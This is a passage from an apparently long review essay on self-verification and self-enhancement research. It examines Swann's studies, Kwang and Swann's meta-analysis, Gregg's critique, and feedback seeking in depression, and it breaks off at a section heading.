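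A partner can also keep a self-view from changing. Swann and Predmore (1985) brought couples into the laboratory and gave one member of each couple feedback that contradicted his or her self-view. They then measured how far the self-view moved toward the feedback. Some people sat with a partner who saw them much as they saw themselves, and others with a partner whose view differed more. Those whose partner shared their self-view changed relatively little, whether that self-view was positive or negative. A wife who agrees that her husband is awkward may therefore help to keep him thinking so, even if she means no harm and he didn't choose her for that opinion.

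Rusbult, Van Lange and colleagues (2000) followed couples over time and found that people who thought their relationship was better than other people's were more likely to stay in it, and that their relationships improved. This gives the case for positive illusions some support that a single questionnaire cannot. But the participants were judging their relationship, not a partner's character, and committed people tended to judge it more favorably to begin with. To tell whether people choose critical partners or come to agree with their partners' criticism, researchers would need to measure both partners' opinions when they first met and again for years afterward, including in couples who broke up.

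People with negative self-views might also end up with partners who think little of them for a simpler reason. In Murray's study, people who rated themselves lower also hoped for less from an ideal partner. Someone with low expectations may accept a critical partner because he doesn't think he can do better. His marriage would then look the same as that of a man who wanted his faults confirmed, even though he had no such wish.

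### Abuse

None of this research supports the claim that abused people want to be abused, though the idea that some people prefer partners who think badly of them is easily misread that way. The participants judged qualities such as athletic ability and musical talent, and a low rating for musical talent has little in common with insults, threats or violence. A woman may want her husband to know that she is disorganized and still be hurt when he humiliates her for it.

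Swann linked negative self-views to abuse through the partner's behavior. People often feel that a partner's shortcomings reflect on them, so they may resent a partner in whom they see many. Someone with a negative self-view who chooses a partner with a similarly low opinion of them therefore runs a greater risk that the partner will reject them altogether, and perhaps abuse them. On this account, the person need not want or expect the abuse. Swann added that women with low self-esteem seemed especially likely to marry hostile, arrogant and domineering men, and that women involved with such men were especially likely to report physical abuse. His source was a 1995 conference paper he wrote with a colleague, which is weak support for such a serious claim.

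Women who have lived with a hostile man may think less of themselves because of how he treated them. Shackelford (2001) studied 214 married people on the premise that a spouse's behavior affects self-esteem, and looked at 15 kinds of upsetting behavior, including condescension, jealousy, infidelity and abuse. If abuse lowers self-esteem, low self-esteem will be common among abused women even if it played no part in their choice of husband.

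Swann opened his 1997 article with a case from a psychiatric paper on "self-defeating personality disorder." The patient, Ms. W, wrongly believed that her kind partner was unfaithful, and she grew more depressed the better he treated her. The writer concluded that she in some respects preferred suffering to kindness. A clinician can easily make this inference, but it goes too far. A woman with a history of abuse may distrust kindness because earlier partners were kind before they hurt her, and she may look for signs of betrayal because she dreads it. The American Psychiatric Association left the diagnosis out of its 1994 manual after critics objected that it blamed abused women for their own abuse.

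## When people with low self-esteem prefer praise

People with negative self-views do not always choose criticism over praise. In some experiments, a small change to the situation, such as less time to decide, led them to choose praise as readily as anyone else. Self-verification theory allows for this because it holds that they want praise as well as confirmation of their self-views. Their choice depends on which matters more to them, and circumstances can change how much each one matters.

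### Choosing in a hurry

In 1990 Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested which evaluator people choose to meet when they cannot think carefully. Ashokkumar and Swann describe two versions of the experiment. In one, participants who had to choose in a hurry picked the favorable evaluator, whatever they thought of themselves. Those with negative self-views picked the critic only if they had time to think. In the other version, participants rehearsed a phone number while they chose, and those with negative self-views again picked the favorable evaluator.

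Hixon and Swann (1993) explain that people must call their self-views to mind before they can choose someone who shares them. Remembering the phone number apparently used up the attention participants needed to do this. Confusion would not explain the result, because confused people would have chosen more or less at random, so about half would have picked the critic.

The experiments don't show whether people with negative self-views really want what they choose quickly or what they choose after reflection. Given time, they may only talk themselves out of something they would enjoy. Or the considered choice may be the better guide, as we usually assume when someone regrets an impulse purchase. Either way, researchers who measure quick reactions should expect to find more self-enhancement than those who let people deliberate.

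### Hearing about strengths or weaknesses

In the usual experiment, both evaluations concern the same quality, so a person with a negative self-view must choose between praise and confirmation. Outside the laboratory, she can often get both by steering the conversation toward something she is good at. Swann and colleagues tested this in 1989 with 42 women at the University of Texas who believed a computer was analyzing their personalities.

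The women first ranked five attributes, such as intelligence and sports, by how much they wanted to read the computer's comments on each. Then, for each attribute, they chose two of six questions for the computer to answer. Three questions asked for favorable feedback, such as the woman's greatest asset at sports, and three asked for unfavorable feedback, such as her largest problem. The table shows the results for the 20 women who rated themselves 6 or more out of 10 on their best attribute and 4 or less on their worst.

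| | Best attribute | Worst attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank (5 = most wanted) | 4.05 | 1.95 |
| Women who ranked it first | 50% | 5% |
| Women who ranked it last | 5% | 55% |
| Good-news questions chosen, out of 2 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| Bad-news questions chosen, out of 2 | 0.70 | 1.25 |

Most of the women, including most of those with low self-esteem, preferred to read about their strengths. But when they had to ask about their worst attribute, they mostly asked for negative feedback. Global self-esteem had no detectable effect on which questions they chose, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 20. The two differences in question choice narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055 and .056), while the contrast between the best and worst attributes met it (p = .017).

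Because a computer cannot take offense or end a friendship, the researchers repeated the study with 48 pairs of first-year roommates, who expected the answers to come from each other. The pattern was the same, though the main analysis seems to have included only ten people with a clear strength and a clear weakness. Students who asked for more unfavorable feedback had roommates who thought less of them and were less eager to keep living with them. Swann and colleagues thought that asking for criticism might put roommates off, but these students may also have been harder to live with and aware of it.

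In a third study, students who were strangers met in groups of four, introduced themselves and rated one another. The researchers then gave each student three invented evaluations. One praised the student's best attribute, a second praised the worst, and the third criticized the worst, matching the student's own low rating exactly. Of the 26 students, 22 would rather meet the person who praised their best attribute than the person who criticized their worst. The same number preferred praise of their best attribute to praise of their worst, which suggests that they wanted praise they could believe.

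When the choice was between praise and criticism of their worst attribute, 16 of the 26 students chose the critic. Twenty-six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so this study alone is weak evidence of a preference for criticism. The students' ratings of how strongly they preferred each person leaned the same way but were also not quite statistically significant.

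These results suggest that a man with low self-esteem who cooks well would rather hear about his cooking than about his dullness. Swann and colleagues doubted that he could arrange to hear only about his cooking. Some qualities, such as likability and dominance, matter so much in dealing with people that others nearly always form an opinion of them. If he thinks he is dislikable, he will often meet people who disagree, and then he can't satisfy both his desire for praise and his desire to have his view of himself confirmed.

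### How negative and how certain a self-view is

The 22 women missing from the table did not show the same interest in bad news. When Swann and colleagues included all 42, the average woman chose one good-news and one bad-news question about her worst attribute. In the full sample, 29% rated themselves above average even on their "worst" attribute, so most of them had no negative self-view to confirm. Other studies of the period also found that people with only slightly negative self-views did not prefer unfavorable feedback.

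A very negative self-view should increase the desire for self-verification because praise contradicts it more sharply and because people with extreme self-views tend to be more certain of them. Someone who is only fairly sure that she is bad at maths loses little by hearing that she is good at it, and may even be relieved. Swann and colleagues suggested that researchers had trouble repeating some findings on self-consistency from the early 1960s because they overlooked such differences in self-views.

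Testing this explanation requires a measure of certainty. In 2006 Frederik Anseel and Filip Lievens published a study of certainty with 389 participants, more than any other study of judgments about feedback that Kwang and Swann collected. Its self-verification effect was slightly negative, at −.08. Kwang and Swann left it out of their final average for judgments because it asked how useful the feedback was for self-improvement, not how accurate it was. The exclusion is reasonable, since people can find feedback useful because it tells them something new, but it removed one of the larger tests of the idea.

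How much a self-view matters to someone might also affect whether they prefer praise, though the effect is harder to predict. An important self-view probably supports more of a person's plans and expectations, which should increase V. But criticism of something a person cares about also hurts more, which should increase E. In the 1989 study, the women reported how important each attribute was to them, and Pelham analyzed their answers in a separate paper.

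### Fear of rejection

An unfavorable evaluation often implies that the evaluator would rather not spend time with the person. Rudich and Vallacher (1999), in *To belong or to self-enhance?*, separated evaluation from interest in a relationship in four studies. Participants chose between two people who differed in how favorably they described the participant and in whether they wanted to get to know them. Participants with high self-esteem chose the person who described them favorably, even if that person showed no interest in a relationship. Those with low self-esteem chose the person who wanted a relationship, even if that person described them unfavorably.

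In one of these studies, the unfavorable evaluator also seemed likely to reject the participant. Participants overall strongly preferred the favorable evaluator, and those with low self-esteem did so even more than the others. This looks like the compensatory version of self-enhancement, in which people who get little praise crave it more, although the participants may have craved acceptance rather than praise.

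Rudich, Sedikides and Gregg (2006) later varied the evaluators' social status in *Self-esteem moderates preferences for accepting versus rejecting interaction partners*. Participants with high and low self-esteem alike chose an accepting person of high status over a rejecting person of low status. When the rejecting person had the higher status, only participants with high self-esteem chose that person. To avoid being rejected, those with low self-esteem apparently gave up the chance to meet someone impressive.

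Kwang and Swann reconcile these results with self-verification theory by arguing that people with negative self-views welcome criticism only as long as it doesn't threaten to end the relationship, since someone who has been abandoned can no longer get confirmation from that relationship. Rudich and Vallacher think instead that some social motives take priority over others, so people who doubt whether others want them seek acceptance first. Both accounts predict that a person with low self-esteem will choose an accepting critic over a rejecting admirer. They would be easier to tell apart if the critic and the admirer were equally keen to be friends, because self-verification theory then predicts a preference for the critic, while a need for acceptance alone predicts no preference.

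Fear of rejection can also make admirers unattractive. Kwang and Swann suggest that people avoid those who think too highly of them because such admirers may eventually be disappointed and leave. If so, people who fear rejection might avoid a critic because he seems hostile, or an admirer because she seems sure to discover their flaws. Unless the theory can predict which fear will be stronger, it can explain either choice.

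Acceptance may also leave people with low self-esteem less sure of who they are, even when they want it. Hoplock (2018) describes an experiment by Stinson and colleagues in which people with low self-esteem felt surer of who they were after meeting a cold, aloof partner, while people with high self-esteem felt surer after meeting a warm one.

### Kwang and Swann's meta-analysis

Before 2010, prominent reviewers often cited a single 1993 article by the psychologist Constantine Sedikides as proof that self-enhancement was a stronger motive than self-verification. Kwang and Swann objected that five of its six studies had not measured participants' existing self-views and so could not test self-verification. In the remaining study, the correlations were nearly equal, at .50 for self-enhancement and .46 for self-verification.

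Kwang and Swann searched five databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and asked other researchers for studies they might have missed. They kept studies that measured self-views and reported enough information to calculate both effects. They then removed studies whose design, in their judgment, made the comparison unfair. Some recruited only people with negative self-views. Others paired a global self-view with feedback about a specific skill, or statistically removed the effect of people's expectations. They also removed Rudich and Vallacher's study in which the critic seemed likely to reject the participant.

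Each effect is a correlation, which can range from −1 to 1. The self-enhancement effect (E) is the correlation between how favorable feedback is and how favorably people react to it. The self-verification effect (V) is the correlation between how closely feedback matches people's self-views and how favorably they react to it. The averages give more weight to larger studies.

| What the studies measured | Studies | E | V | E − V | Standard error of E − V |
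|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the feedback or evaluator | 25 | .29 | .13 | +.16 | .05 |
| Judgments, such as accuracy | 38 | .18 | .30 | −.12 | .04 |
| Ratings of which feedback people would prefer | 8 | .41 | .27 | +.14 | .14 |
| Choices between evaluators | 5 | .13 | .17 | −.04 | .06 |
| Choices between pieces of feedback | 6 | .11 | .32 | −.21 | .08 |
| Relationship quality, high rejection risk | 10 | .31 | .08 | +.23 | .09 |
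| Relationship quality, low rejection risk | 5 | .05 | .19 | −.14 | .04 |

The last column is based on how much E − V varied between the studies in each row, and is not from Kwang and Swann. A difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The .11 for choices between pieces of feedback differs from the .18 in their text, but it is the average of the six studies in their own table and fits their published confidence interval.

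#### What E − V means

Suppose an experiment includes equal numbers of people with positive and negative self-views, and gives half of each group praise and the other half criticism. Code praise as +1 and criticism as −1, and code a positive self-view as +1 and a negative one as −1. If liking is measured in standard deviations above or below the average, then, ignoring random variation,

liking = E × praise + V × praise × self-view

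In a balanced design like this one, the two correlations can be used as the weights. For someone with a negative self-view, the predicted liking is E − V for praise and V − E for criticism. The difference is therefore 2(E − V), as in the invented ratings earlier.

On ratings of preference, E − V is .41 − .27 = .14. A person with a negative self-view should rate praise .14 standard deviations above average and criticism .14 below, a small preference for praise. On choices between pieces of feedback, E − V is .11 − .32 = −.21, so the same person should lean toward criticism. Given a choice between one favorable and one unfavorable summary, roughly 40% of people with negative self-views would pick the favorable one, compared with about 70% of people with positive self-views. These percentages are approximate because the studies had different designs and some offered more than two options.

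The V in this calculation also applies to people with fairly extreme self-views, since many of the experiments recruited only high and low scorers. Someone whose self-esteem is a little below average would probably have a smaller V and might lean toward praise on both measures.

The difference between ratings and choices also matters for AI assistants, because companies train them on several kinds of approval signal.

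#### Feelings and judgments

The results for feelings are the best evidence that people with negative self-views enjoy praise. Kwang and Swann denied that feelings show what people want. They argued that praise usually comes with good things, such as a job offer or a new friend, and people may feel good about it for that reason. This is a fair point, but it also applies to confirmation, which, on Swann's theory, people value partly because it makes life more predictable.

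Most of these studies relied on people's reports of how they felt, but in *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk and three colleagues measured physical reactions. According to Ashokkumar and Swann, when people with negative self-views received favorable feedback, their blood pressure, expressions and posture suggested that they felt threatened. Unfavorable feedback aroused them in a way that psychologists associate with approaching something rather than avoiding it. A person might therefore truthfully report enjoying a compliment while her body reacts to it as a threat.

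The average for judgments combines two kinds of judgment that gave different results. On ratings of accuracy, the final averages were .31 for E and .33 for V, so people with negative self-views should find praise and criticism about equally accurate. The advantage for self-verification came mostly from studies of how people explain success and failure, where the averages were .14 for E and .27 for V. In those studies, people with low self-esteem were more inclined than others to blame themselves for failure and to credit luck for success. This fits the theory, but it is quite different from finding a critic more believable than an admirer.

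#### How reliable the differences are

Kwang and Swann reported that self-verification was significantly stronger than self-enhancement in studies of feedback seeking, which combine the three rows on ratings and choices. The average difference (E − V) was −.028, with a 95% confidence interval from −.040 to −.016. This interval appears to treat all 1,624 participants as separate measurements of the difference. But each study gives only one estimate of it, and people in the same study share its procedure, materials and laboratory practices. The interval should therefore depend on how much the estimates varied across the 19 studies.

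The standard deviation of E − V across studies was .25. Dividing this by the square root of 1,624 gives a standard error of about .006, which matches the published interval. Dividing it by the square root of 19 instead gives a standard error of about .057 and an interval from roughly −.15 to +.09. Kwang and Swann's data are therefore compatible with a moderate advantage for either motive in feedback seeking overall.

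Feelings favored self-enhancement and judgments favored self-verification by about three standard errors, and both results survive the same correction. The difference for choices between pieces of feedback also survives, but it is based on six studies and could change a good deal if researchers added a few more. The preference for praise on ratings does not survive, because one study with a very large effect accounts for much of it.

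The ratings and choices also tended to come from different laboratories. Swann was an author of five of the six studies of choices between pieces of feedback, but only three of the eight rating studies. V was larger than E in those three rating studies and smaller in the other five. Ratings and choices may therefore differ less than the averages suggest.

Of the 19 studies of feedback seeking, the ten that Swann co-wrote have weighted averages of .05 for E (self-enhancement) and .23 for V (self-verification). The nine by other researchers have averages of .37 and .27. The other researchers found self-verification about as strong as Swann did, which is encouraging for the theory, but they found much more self-enhancement. In their studies, people with negative self-views leaned slightly toward praise.

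Part of this gap may come from how Kwang and Swann recorded the results. Six of the 19 studies have a self-enhancement effect of exactly .00, and five of those six are Swann's. Real data rarely produce an exact zero, so Kwang and Swann may have entered zero when a paper reported no significant effect and gave no figure, which would make E look smaller than it was. Swann's group also tended to recruit people with extreme self-views, which could raise V but would not explain a low E.

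Kwang and Swann list the well-known 1992 experiment by Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler with an E of .14 and a V of .13, which would mean that people with negative self-views had almost no preference between the two evaluators. But Swann has described them as preferring the critic. The roommate study by Swann and Pelham appears in the same list with the same two numbers, so one of the entries could be a copying error.

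#### Sorting relationships by rejection risk

Kwang and Swann divided relationship studies into two groups by how likely criticism was to threaten the relationship. The high-risk group contained all studies of dating couples, along with marriage studies that asked about global worth or about qualities that matter a great deal to a marriage, such as warmth. The low-risk group contained marriage studies of specific qualities such as intelligence or athletic ability. A wife can think her husband is unathletic and still want to stay with him, but she may not want to stay if she thinks he is cold and thoughtless.

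This sorting helps to explain why Swann and Murray reached opposite conclusions about marriage, since Murray's questionnaire asked about warmth and patience. But Kwang and Swann sorted the studies after many of the results were known, including those they were trying to explain. None of the studies measured how likely people thought their partner was to leave. Neff and Karney asked the same couples about both global and specific qualities, so two of their studies appear in both groups. The couples' risk of divorce was the same in both cases, so the results must differ because of the kind of quality, not because of how secure the marriage was.

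The averages also depend on a few studies. In the high-risk group, a study of dating couples by Katz and Beach (2000) had a self-verification effect of .88, the opposite of what the sorting predicts. Without it, the group's average V falls from .08 to −.04. In the low-risk group, the two largest self-verification effects came from Swann's own studies of marital intimacy. Without them, V still averages .14 and E averages .05, so the pattern does not depend on his work alone, but only three studies remain.

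Kwang and Swann also left out a relevant result from 2000, when Murray, Holmes and Griffin gave married participants the questionnaire that Swann's group uses, which asks about specific qualities, and found self-enhancement but not self-verification. They excluded it because many of the participants described as married were living together unmarried. When Murray later removed the unmarried couples, self-verification appeared among the men, though only at p < .07. The result is ambiguous enough to justify some caution about including it, but it would have been one of very few tests of the low-risk prediction by researchers who doubted the theory.

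#### Later evidence

No later meta-analysis seems to compare the two motives in this way. In a more recent test, *Do people want to be flattered or understood?*, Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues (2013) asked people in the United States, India and Taiwan to judge how accurate favorable and unfavorable evaluations of their social skills were. In all three countries, the judgments depended on people's self-views, as self-verification theory predicts.

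In the first experiment, 108 Americans and 108 Indians read short comments and imagined that acquaintances, employers or friends had made them. Americans with negative self-views found the unfavorable comments more accurate. In the second experiment, 44 American and 42 Taiwanese students received numerical ratings they believed were from other students, but Americans with negative self-views found the favorable ratings more accurate.

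Seih and colleagues suspect that people can agree with vaguely worded criticism without feeling much threatened, whereas a low number is harder to soften. That may be right, but participants only imagined the evaluations in the first experiment and thought they were real in the second, and real criticism may be harder to accept. Both explanations suggest that people with low self-esteem are most willing to agree with criticism when it doesn't hurt much.

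## Whether people want the criticism or only find it credible

People with negative self-views tend to find criticism of themselves more accurate than other people do, so they may choose a critic because they think he is right, even if they don't want the criticism. Aiden Gregg, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, developed this possibility into an objection to self-verification theory as a whole.

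Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, accepted that people with negative self-views often choose critics and that this finding replicates, but he disputed Swann's explanation. Swann had inferred a wish for confirmation from behavior that produces confirmation, which Gregg compared to psychoanalysts inferring a "death instinct" from self-destructive acts. People often do things they would rather not, such as giving up free time for administrative work, because they feel obliged to.

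### The ugly duckling

Gregg imagines a duckling who is sure that he is ugly and longs to be a beautiful swan. He can spend time with either Duckling A, who considers him beautiful, or Duckling B, who considers him ugly, and he chooses B. On Swann's theory, this choice is evidence that he wants to go on believing he is ugly. Gregg argues instead that a duckling who believes he is ugly must also believe that B is right and A is wrong. If he hopes to learn about himself, he has no reason to consult A, however much he wishes A were right.

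Gregg called this raison oblige theory, a play on *noblesse oblige*. The theory holds that people have to believe some things they would rather not, and cannot believe others they would like to, because of the reasons they have. Wishes still have some influence. For example, people tend to rate themselves above average on personality traits, but only when a trait is vague enough to interpret generously. On this account, a depressed person may start from a badly mistaken belief about herself and reason soundly from there.

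An example with invented numbers shows how much reasoning alone could reduce the credibility of praise. Suppose a duckling is 90% sure that he is ugly. He thinks any other duckling is equally likely to be a good judge, who is always right, or a hopeless one, who calls others beautiful or ugly at random. The chance that another duckling is a good judge and calls him beautiful is .5 × .1 = .05, while the chance that it is a hopeless judge and calls him beautiful is .5 × .5 = .25. Once it has praised him, the chance that it is a good judge is therefore .05 / .30, or 17%. If it had called him ugly instead, the chance would be .45 / .70, or 64%.

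| After hearing from | Chance this duckling is a good judge | Chance he is ugly |
|---|---|---|
| A, who calls him beautiful | 17% | 75% |
| B, who calls him ugly | 64% | 96% |

He now has good reason to think B is the better judge, and he can reach that conclusion without wanting to be ugly. But A's praise should still lower his certainty by 15 points, while B's criticism should raise it by only 6. Each further compliment from a separate duckling divides the odds that he is ugly by three, so after three compliments he should think he is more likely beautiful than ugly. If he had started out 99% sure, he would need five. Compliments should make no difference only if he thinks other ducklings praise everybody out of kindness. So Gregg's account predicts that people with firm negative self-views will change their minds slowly, but not that they will reject good evidence indefinitely.

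Gregg's account also covers several findings that Swann had explained by a motive. Gregg argued that people in a hurry choose the admirer because they have no time to judge whether the praise is true, and that people who are certain of a negative self-view choose critics more often because they must disbelieve praise more firmly. In two of Swann's own studies of depressed people, participants' choices depended on how accurate they thought an evaluation was, not on how desirable they found it. Gregg noted that the remarks Swann's group recorded in the think-aloud study are also mostly about accuracy. Both theories fit these results, so Gregg favored his own as simpler, because it needs only ordinary reasoning and Swann's adds a motive.

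Gregg had more trouble explaining the findings on marriage. If people stay with a critical spouse because they think the spouse is right, they should be most committed to spouses they consider perceptive. Swann and his co-workers found no such link. Gregg replied that they had asked about the spouse's perceptiveness in general, not within the marriage, and that the result was as much a problem for Swann's explanation as for his own. He also suggested that someone whose spouse treats her badly may become more committed in order to justify having stayed. That is possible, but his explanation then loses the simplicity that was his main argument for it.

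### Gregg's two questionnaire studies

Earlier researchers had asked people which feedback they would choose and how accurate they found it. Gregg also asked whether people wanted the feedback to be true. In his first study, 179 participants, mostly female students, completed a self-esteem questionnaire and imagined someone making flattering or critical statements about them, such as "As a person, I don't think much of you." They rated how hurt they would feel, how plausible the statements were, and how much they would want them to be true.

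Whatever their self-esteem, participants expected praise to please them and criticism to hurt. Those with lower self-esteem found criticism more plausible and praise less plausible, with correlations of about .4. They also wanted the criticism to be true slightly less than others did (a correlation of about .2), perhaps because criticism is more frightening to someone who suspects it is right. Gregg wrote in one sentence that criticism seemed more plausible as self-esteem rose, but this is almost certainly a slip, because it contradicts his own prediction, his summary of the study and his account of the next one.

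In the second study, 141 high school students and parents said whether they saw themselves as attractive or, in other booklets, as intelligent. They then read that a person called Chris had met them and formed an opinion that either matched or contradicted their self-view. Those with more negative self-views again found criticism more plausible and praise less so, this time with correlations of about .5. But participants' self-views did not reliably predict how much they wanted Chris's opinion to be true or how much they wanted to spend more time with Chris. Nearly everyone wanted praise to be true and criticism to be false.

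Gregg acknowledged that his participants only imagined the feedback, and that he had inferred rather than shown that plausibility leads people to choose critics. Only a quarter of them saw themselves as unattractive, and even fewer as unintelligent. If half the booklets concerned attractiveness, about 18 of their readers thought themselves unattractive, and only about nine of those read that Chris agreed. A group that small could reveal a strong effect on plausibility but easily miss a moderate effect on what people wanted.

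Gregg's question about wanting the criticism to be true also does not test Swann's pragmatic reason. Someone can wish a criticism were false and still want other people to know about the weakness. Gregg deliberately left this reason out because it is not about protecting one's identity, so his results count against the epistemic reason but mostly do not bear on the pragmatic one.

The question about spending time with Chris is closer to Swann's experiments, and the answers are a problem for both theories. Swann would expect people with negative self-views to be more eager than others to spend time with a critical Chris. Gregg would expect them to have more reason to seek him out, because they found him more believable. They were no more eager than others to meet him. However, participants considered only one Chris and did not have to choose between a critic and an admirer, so Gregg's studies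 did not reproduce the choice that his theory is meant to explain.

### Balanced choices

Lauren Alloy and A. J. Lipman had already questioned the motive in their 1992 response to Swann's research on depression, *Depression and Selection of Positive and Negative Social Feedback*. They interpreted the depressed participants' choices as balanced rather than biased toward criticism. People who are not depressed strongly favor praise, so anyone who gives positive and negative feedback equal weight will look self-critical by comparison.

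Several results fit this interpretation. In one of Swann's studies, depressed people wanted friends and dating partners to see them less favorably than other people wanted to be seen, but not unfavorably. The seventh-graders with the lowest opinions of themselves mostly chose good news and bad news about equally often. But when R. Brian Giesler, Swann and a third researcher offered depressed people a choice between a favorable and an unfavorable assessment of their personality in 1996, most chose the unfavorable one.

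People who choose the critic half the time may also be self-verifying. Someone who wants praise and confirmation equally (E = V) will choose this way, but so will someone who wants neither and is only curious. Alloy and Lipman's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that depressed people generally prefer criticism, but it does not show whether they have a motive to confirm their self-views.

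### Blood pressure, faces and collages

People may not admit on a questionnaire that they are comfortable with criticism, because they answer as they think they should, or they may not know that they are. Ayduk and her colleagues therefore looked for reactions that are harder to control. They had 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard give a speech in a mock job interview. The two interviewers either nodded, smiled and praised the student's clarity, or frowned and said the student could be much clearer.

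Students reported feeling worse after criticism whatever their self-esteem, which agrees with Gregg. But after criticism, blood pressure during the questions that followed rose more in students with higher self-esteem. Students with lower self-esteem had somewhat higher blood pressure after praise than after criticism, but that difference was not statistically reliable. At Berkeley, students with high self-esteem looked much unhappier after criticism than after praise, while the faces and posture of those with low self-esteem differed little. At Harvard, the students then made collages, which six professional artists judged for creativity. Students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise.

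These results are weaker than Ashokkumar and Swann's summary suggests, in which praise appeared to threaten people with negative self-views. Apart from the collages, the clear differences came from students with high self-esteem, who reacted badly to criticism. The "low" self-esteem was also low only relative to other students. On a scale from 1 to 6, a student one standard deviation below average scored about 4.3 at Berkeley and 3.9 at Harvard, both above the midpoint.

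Gregg could explain most of this without a motive. A student who hears praise she does not believe may feel uneasy because the interviewers have misjudged her, or because they will now expect more. Ayduk and her colleagues conceded that students with low self-esteem might have discounted the praise, and that the students' physical reactions might partly reflect disagreement. They did not cite Gregg's paper, and he and Swann do not seem to have debated it in print. Others still treat the motive as established. *How mood shapes belief updating bias in depression*, a 2025 review, attributes depressed people's choices to a "desire to confirm negative self-related judgments" that outweighs their need for praise.

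Swann's more direct reply is his finding that depressed people become more interested in hearing about their weaknesses after someone has praised them. Disbelief would lead them to ignore the praise, but it would not obviously make them want criticism more. Gregg mentioned this finding without explaining it. He could have said that people who have just heard something they think is false will look for something true, but this comes close to conceding that a mismatch with their self-view itself gives them a reason to seek confirmation.

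### Symptoms that do not exist

A more recent experiment tried to separate the self-verification motive from the desire for accurate information. Hart, Breeden and colleagues (2021), in *Depression and the Adoption of Faux Depression Symptoms*, told 349 students about a made-up brain type that supposedly goes with depression. They told some students that people with this brain type see colors fade as they look at them, and told others that the colors grow more intense. The students then looked at five colored squares for 15 seconds each and rated how the colors had changed, although none had.

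Students with more symptoms of depression tended to report whichever change supposedly indicated a depressed brain. A second experiment with 204 students gave a similar but weaker result. Because the students had no one to impress and were not learning anything true about themselves, the researchers concluded that the more depressed students were confirming their view of themselves as depressed. More than half the students in the first experiment said they had not altered their answers, and the pattern appeared among them too.

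Expectation would produce the same pattern, even in students with no wish to be depressed. A student who thinks she is depressed, and has just read that depressed people see colors fade, will expect to see fading. The squares did not change but she had to report some change, so she had little besides her expectation to go on. Most of the difference came from the least depressed students, who reported the opposite of the supposed symptom. Students one standard deviation above average in depression reported the symptom only slightly, and in the second experiment this tendency was not statistically reliable.

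The same objection applies to a follow-up on memory. Hart, Cease and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect*, reported two preregistered studies in which people who were more depressed remembered the past in ways that made them seem more depressed. But people usually fill gaps in memory with what they already believe about themselves.

### Whether good evidence changes people's minds

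The two theories imply different ways of helping. If people reject praise because they don't believe it, more believable praise should help, such as specific evidence from someone who knows them well and has no reason to flatter. Gregg thought the challenge was to find ways of convincing depressed people, and worried that Swann's theory was needlessly pessimistic about their chances. If people also want to keep their negative self-view, believable praise might make things worse, because it threatens that view more than empty flattery does.

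In an unpublished 1999 experiment by Elizabeth Pinel and Swann, people with negative self-views were more anxious after praise, at least when it came from a credible source. Gregg suggested that they were distressed to realize that they were not entitled to believe it. This reply is strained, because a credible source would entitle them to believe it. Still, an unpublished result is weak evidence, and the participants could also have been anxious because they had begun to believe the praise and feared they would not live up to it.

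In *Aberrant insula activity to negative and reduced learning from positive feedback*, Czekalla and colleagues (2026) tracked how people with and without depression changed their beliefs about their own ability. Participants estimated things like the weight of animals and the height of buildings, and got feedback after each attempt. The researchers explain in *The compliment that changes nothing* that the depressed group as a whole learned about their ability much as the others did. Within that group, people with more severe symptoms changed their beliefs less after unexpectedly good feedback (r = −.51), but symptom severity was unrelated to how much they learned from unexpectedly bad feedback (r = .03). The researchers suggest that good news may seem less plausible to someone whose negative self-view is already firm, which is close to Gregg's explanation. But a motive to keep that self-view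 would produce the same correlation.

Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, found that people changed their beliefs about their ability less when they attributed feedback to external causes. Someone who thinks she did well because the test was easy has no reason to think better of herself, whether or not she wants to.

Changing how people interpret the evidence is a more direct test, because it should help if disbelief is the obstacle. According to *You Were Better Than Expected*, a 2022 paper on how expectations change, earlier research found that this affects how much expectations shift in people with major depression. That supports Gregg, though the expectations were not beliefs about being worthless, which may be harder to give up. The effect seems to be absent in people without a diagnosis. In *No Evidence for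 the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs*, Kube and Glombiewski (2021) encouraged some participants to explain away surprising feedback about their performance, discouraged others from doing so, and did neither with a third group. Across three experiments with 99, 93 and 118 people, they found no evidence that explaining feedback away affected how much people changed their beliefs about themselves, whether the feedback was unexpectedly good or bad.

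## Negative feedback seeking in depression

Depressed people usually think badly of themselves, so self-verification theory predicts that they will seek criticism of themselves, either by asking for it or by choosing it over praise. Psychologists call this negative feedback seeking. Yet many depressed people also engage in excessive reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking others for proof of their love or of one's own worth, even after they have given it. It is hard to see why one person would do both, and researchers have disagreed about which better explains why depressed people's relationships so often go wrong.

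### Coyne's interpersonal theory

In 1976 the American psychologist James Coyne proposed an interpersonal theory of depression, in which other people's reactions help to keep a depressed person depressed. Suppose a depressed man feels guilty and useless, and asks his girlfriend whether she still loves him. She says she does. He can't tell whether she means it or said it because he asked, so a few days later he asks again. She grows annoyed but feels bad about it because he is suffering, so she keeps reassuring him while spending more evenings out. He notices that her behavior doesn't match her words, which gives him more reason to doubt her. He asks more often and shows more distress, and she withdraws further, perhaps for good, leaving him with less support and more reason to be depressed.

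Coyne thought that many depressed people were partly right to doubt their support, because the people around them were hiding irritation behind kind words. Psychologists had mostly assumed that depressed people had support and failed to see it. Coyne's account also gives depressed people a good reason to discount reassurance. Most people will say "of course I love you" to someone in distress whether or not it is true, so the answer carries little information.

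In an experiment Coyne published the same year, students who had talked by phone with a depressed patient felt more depressed, anxious and hostile afterward, and were less willing to have further contact, than students who had talked with someone who was not depressed. Other researchers have found similar reactions, even to actors pretending to be depressed. But a single call between strangers can't show the repeated asking and doubting that Coyne's theory describes.

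One theory holds that depressed people drive others away by trying too hard to get praise from them. Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, called this the "ironic" view. It does not require that depressed people want criticism. Swann explains the same rejection by arguing that depressed people end up with critical company partly because they prefer it.

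### Joiner's combined account

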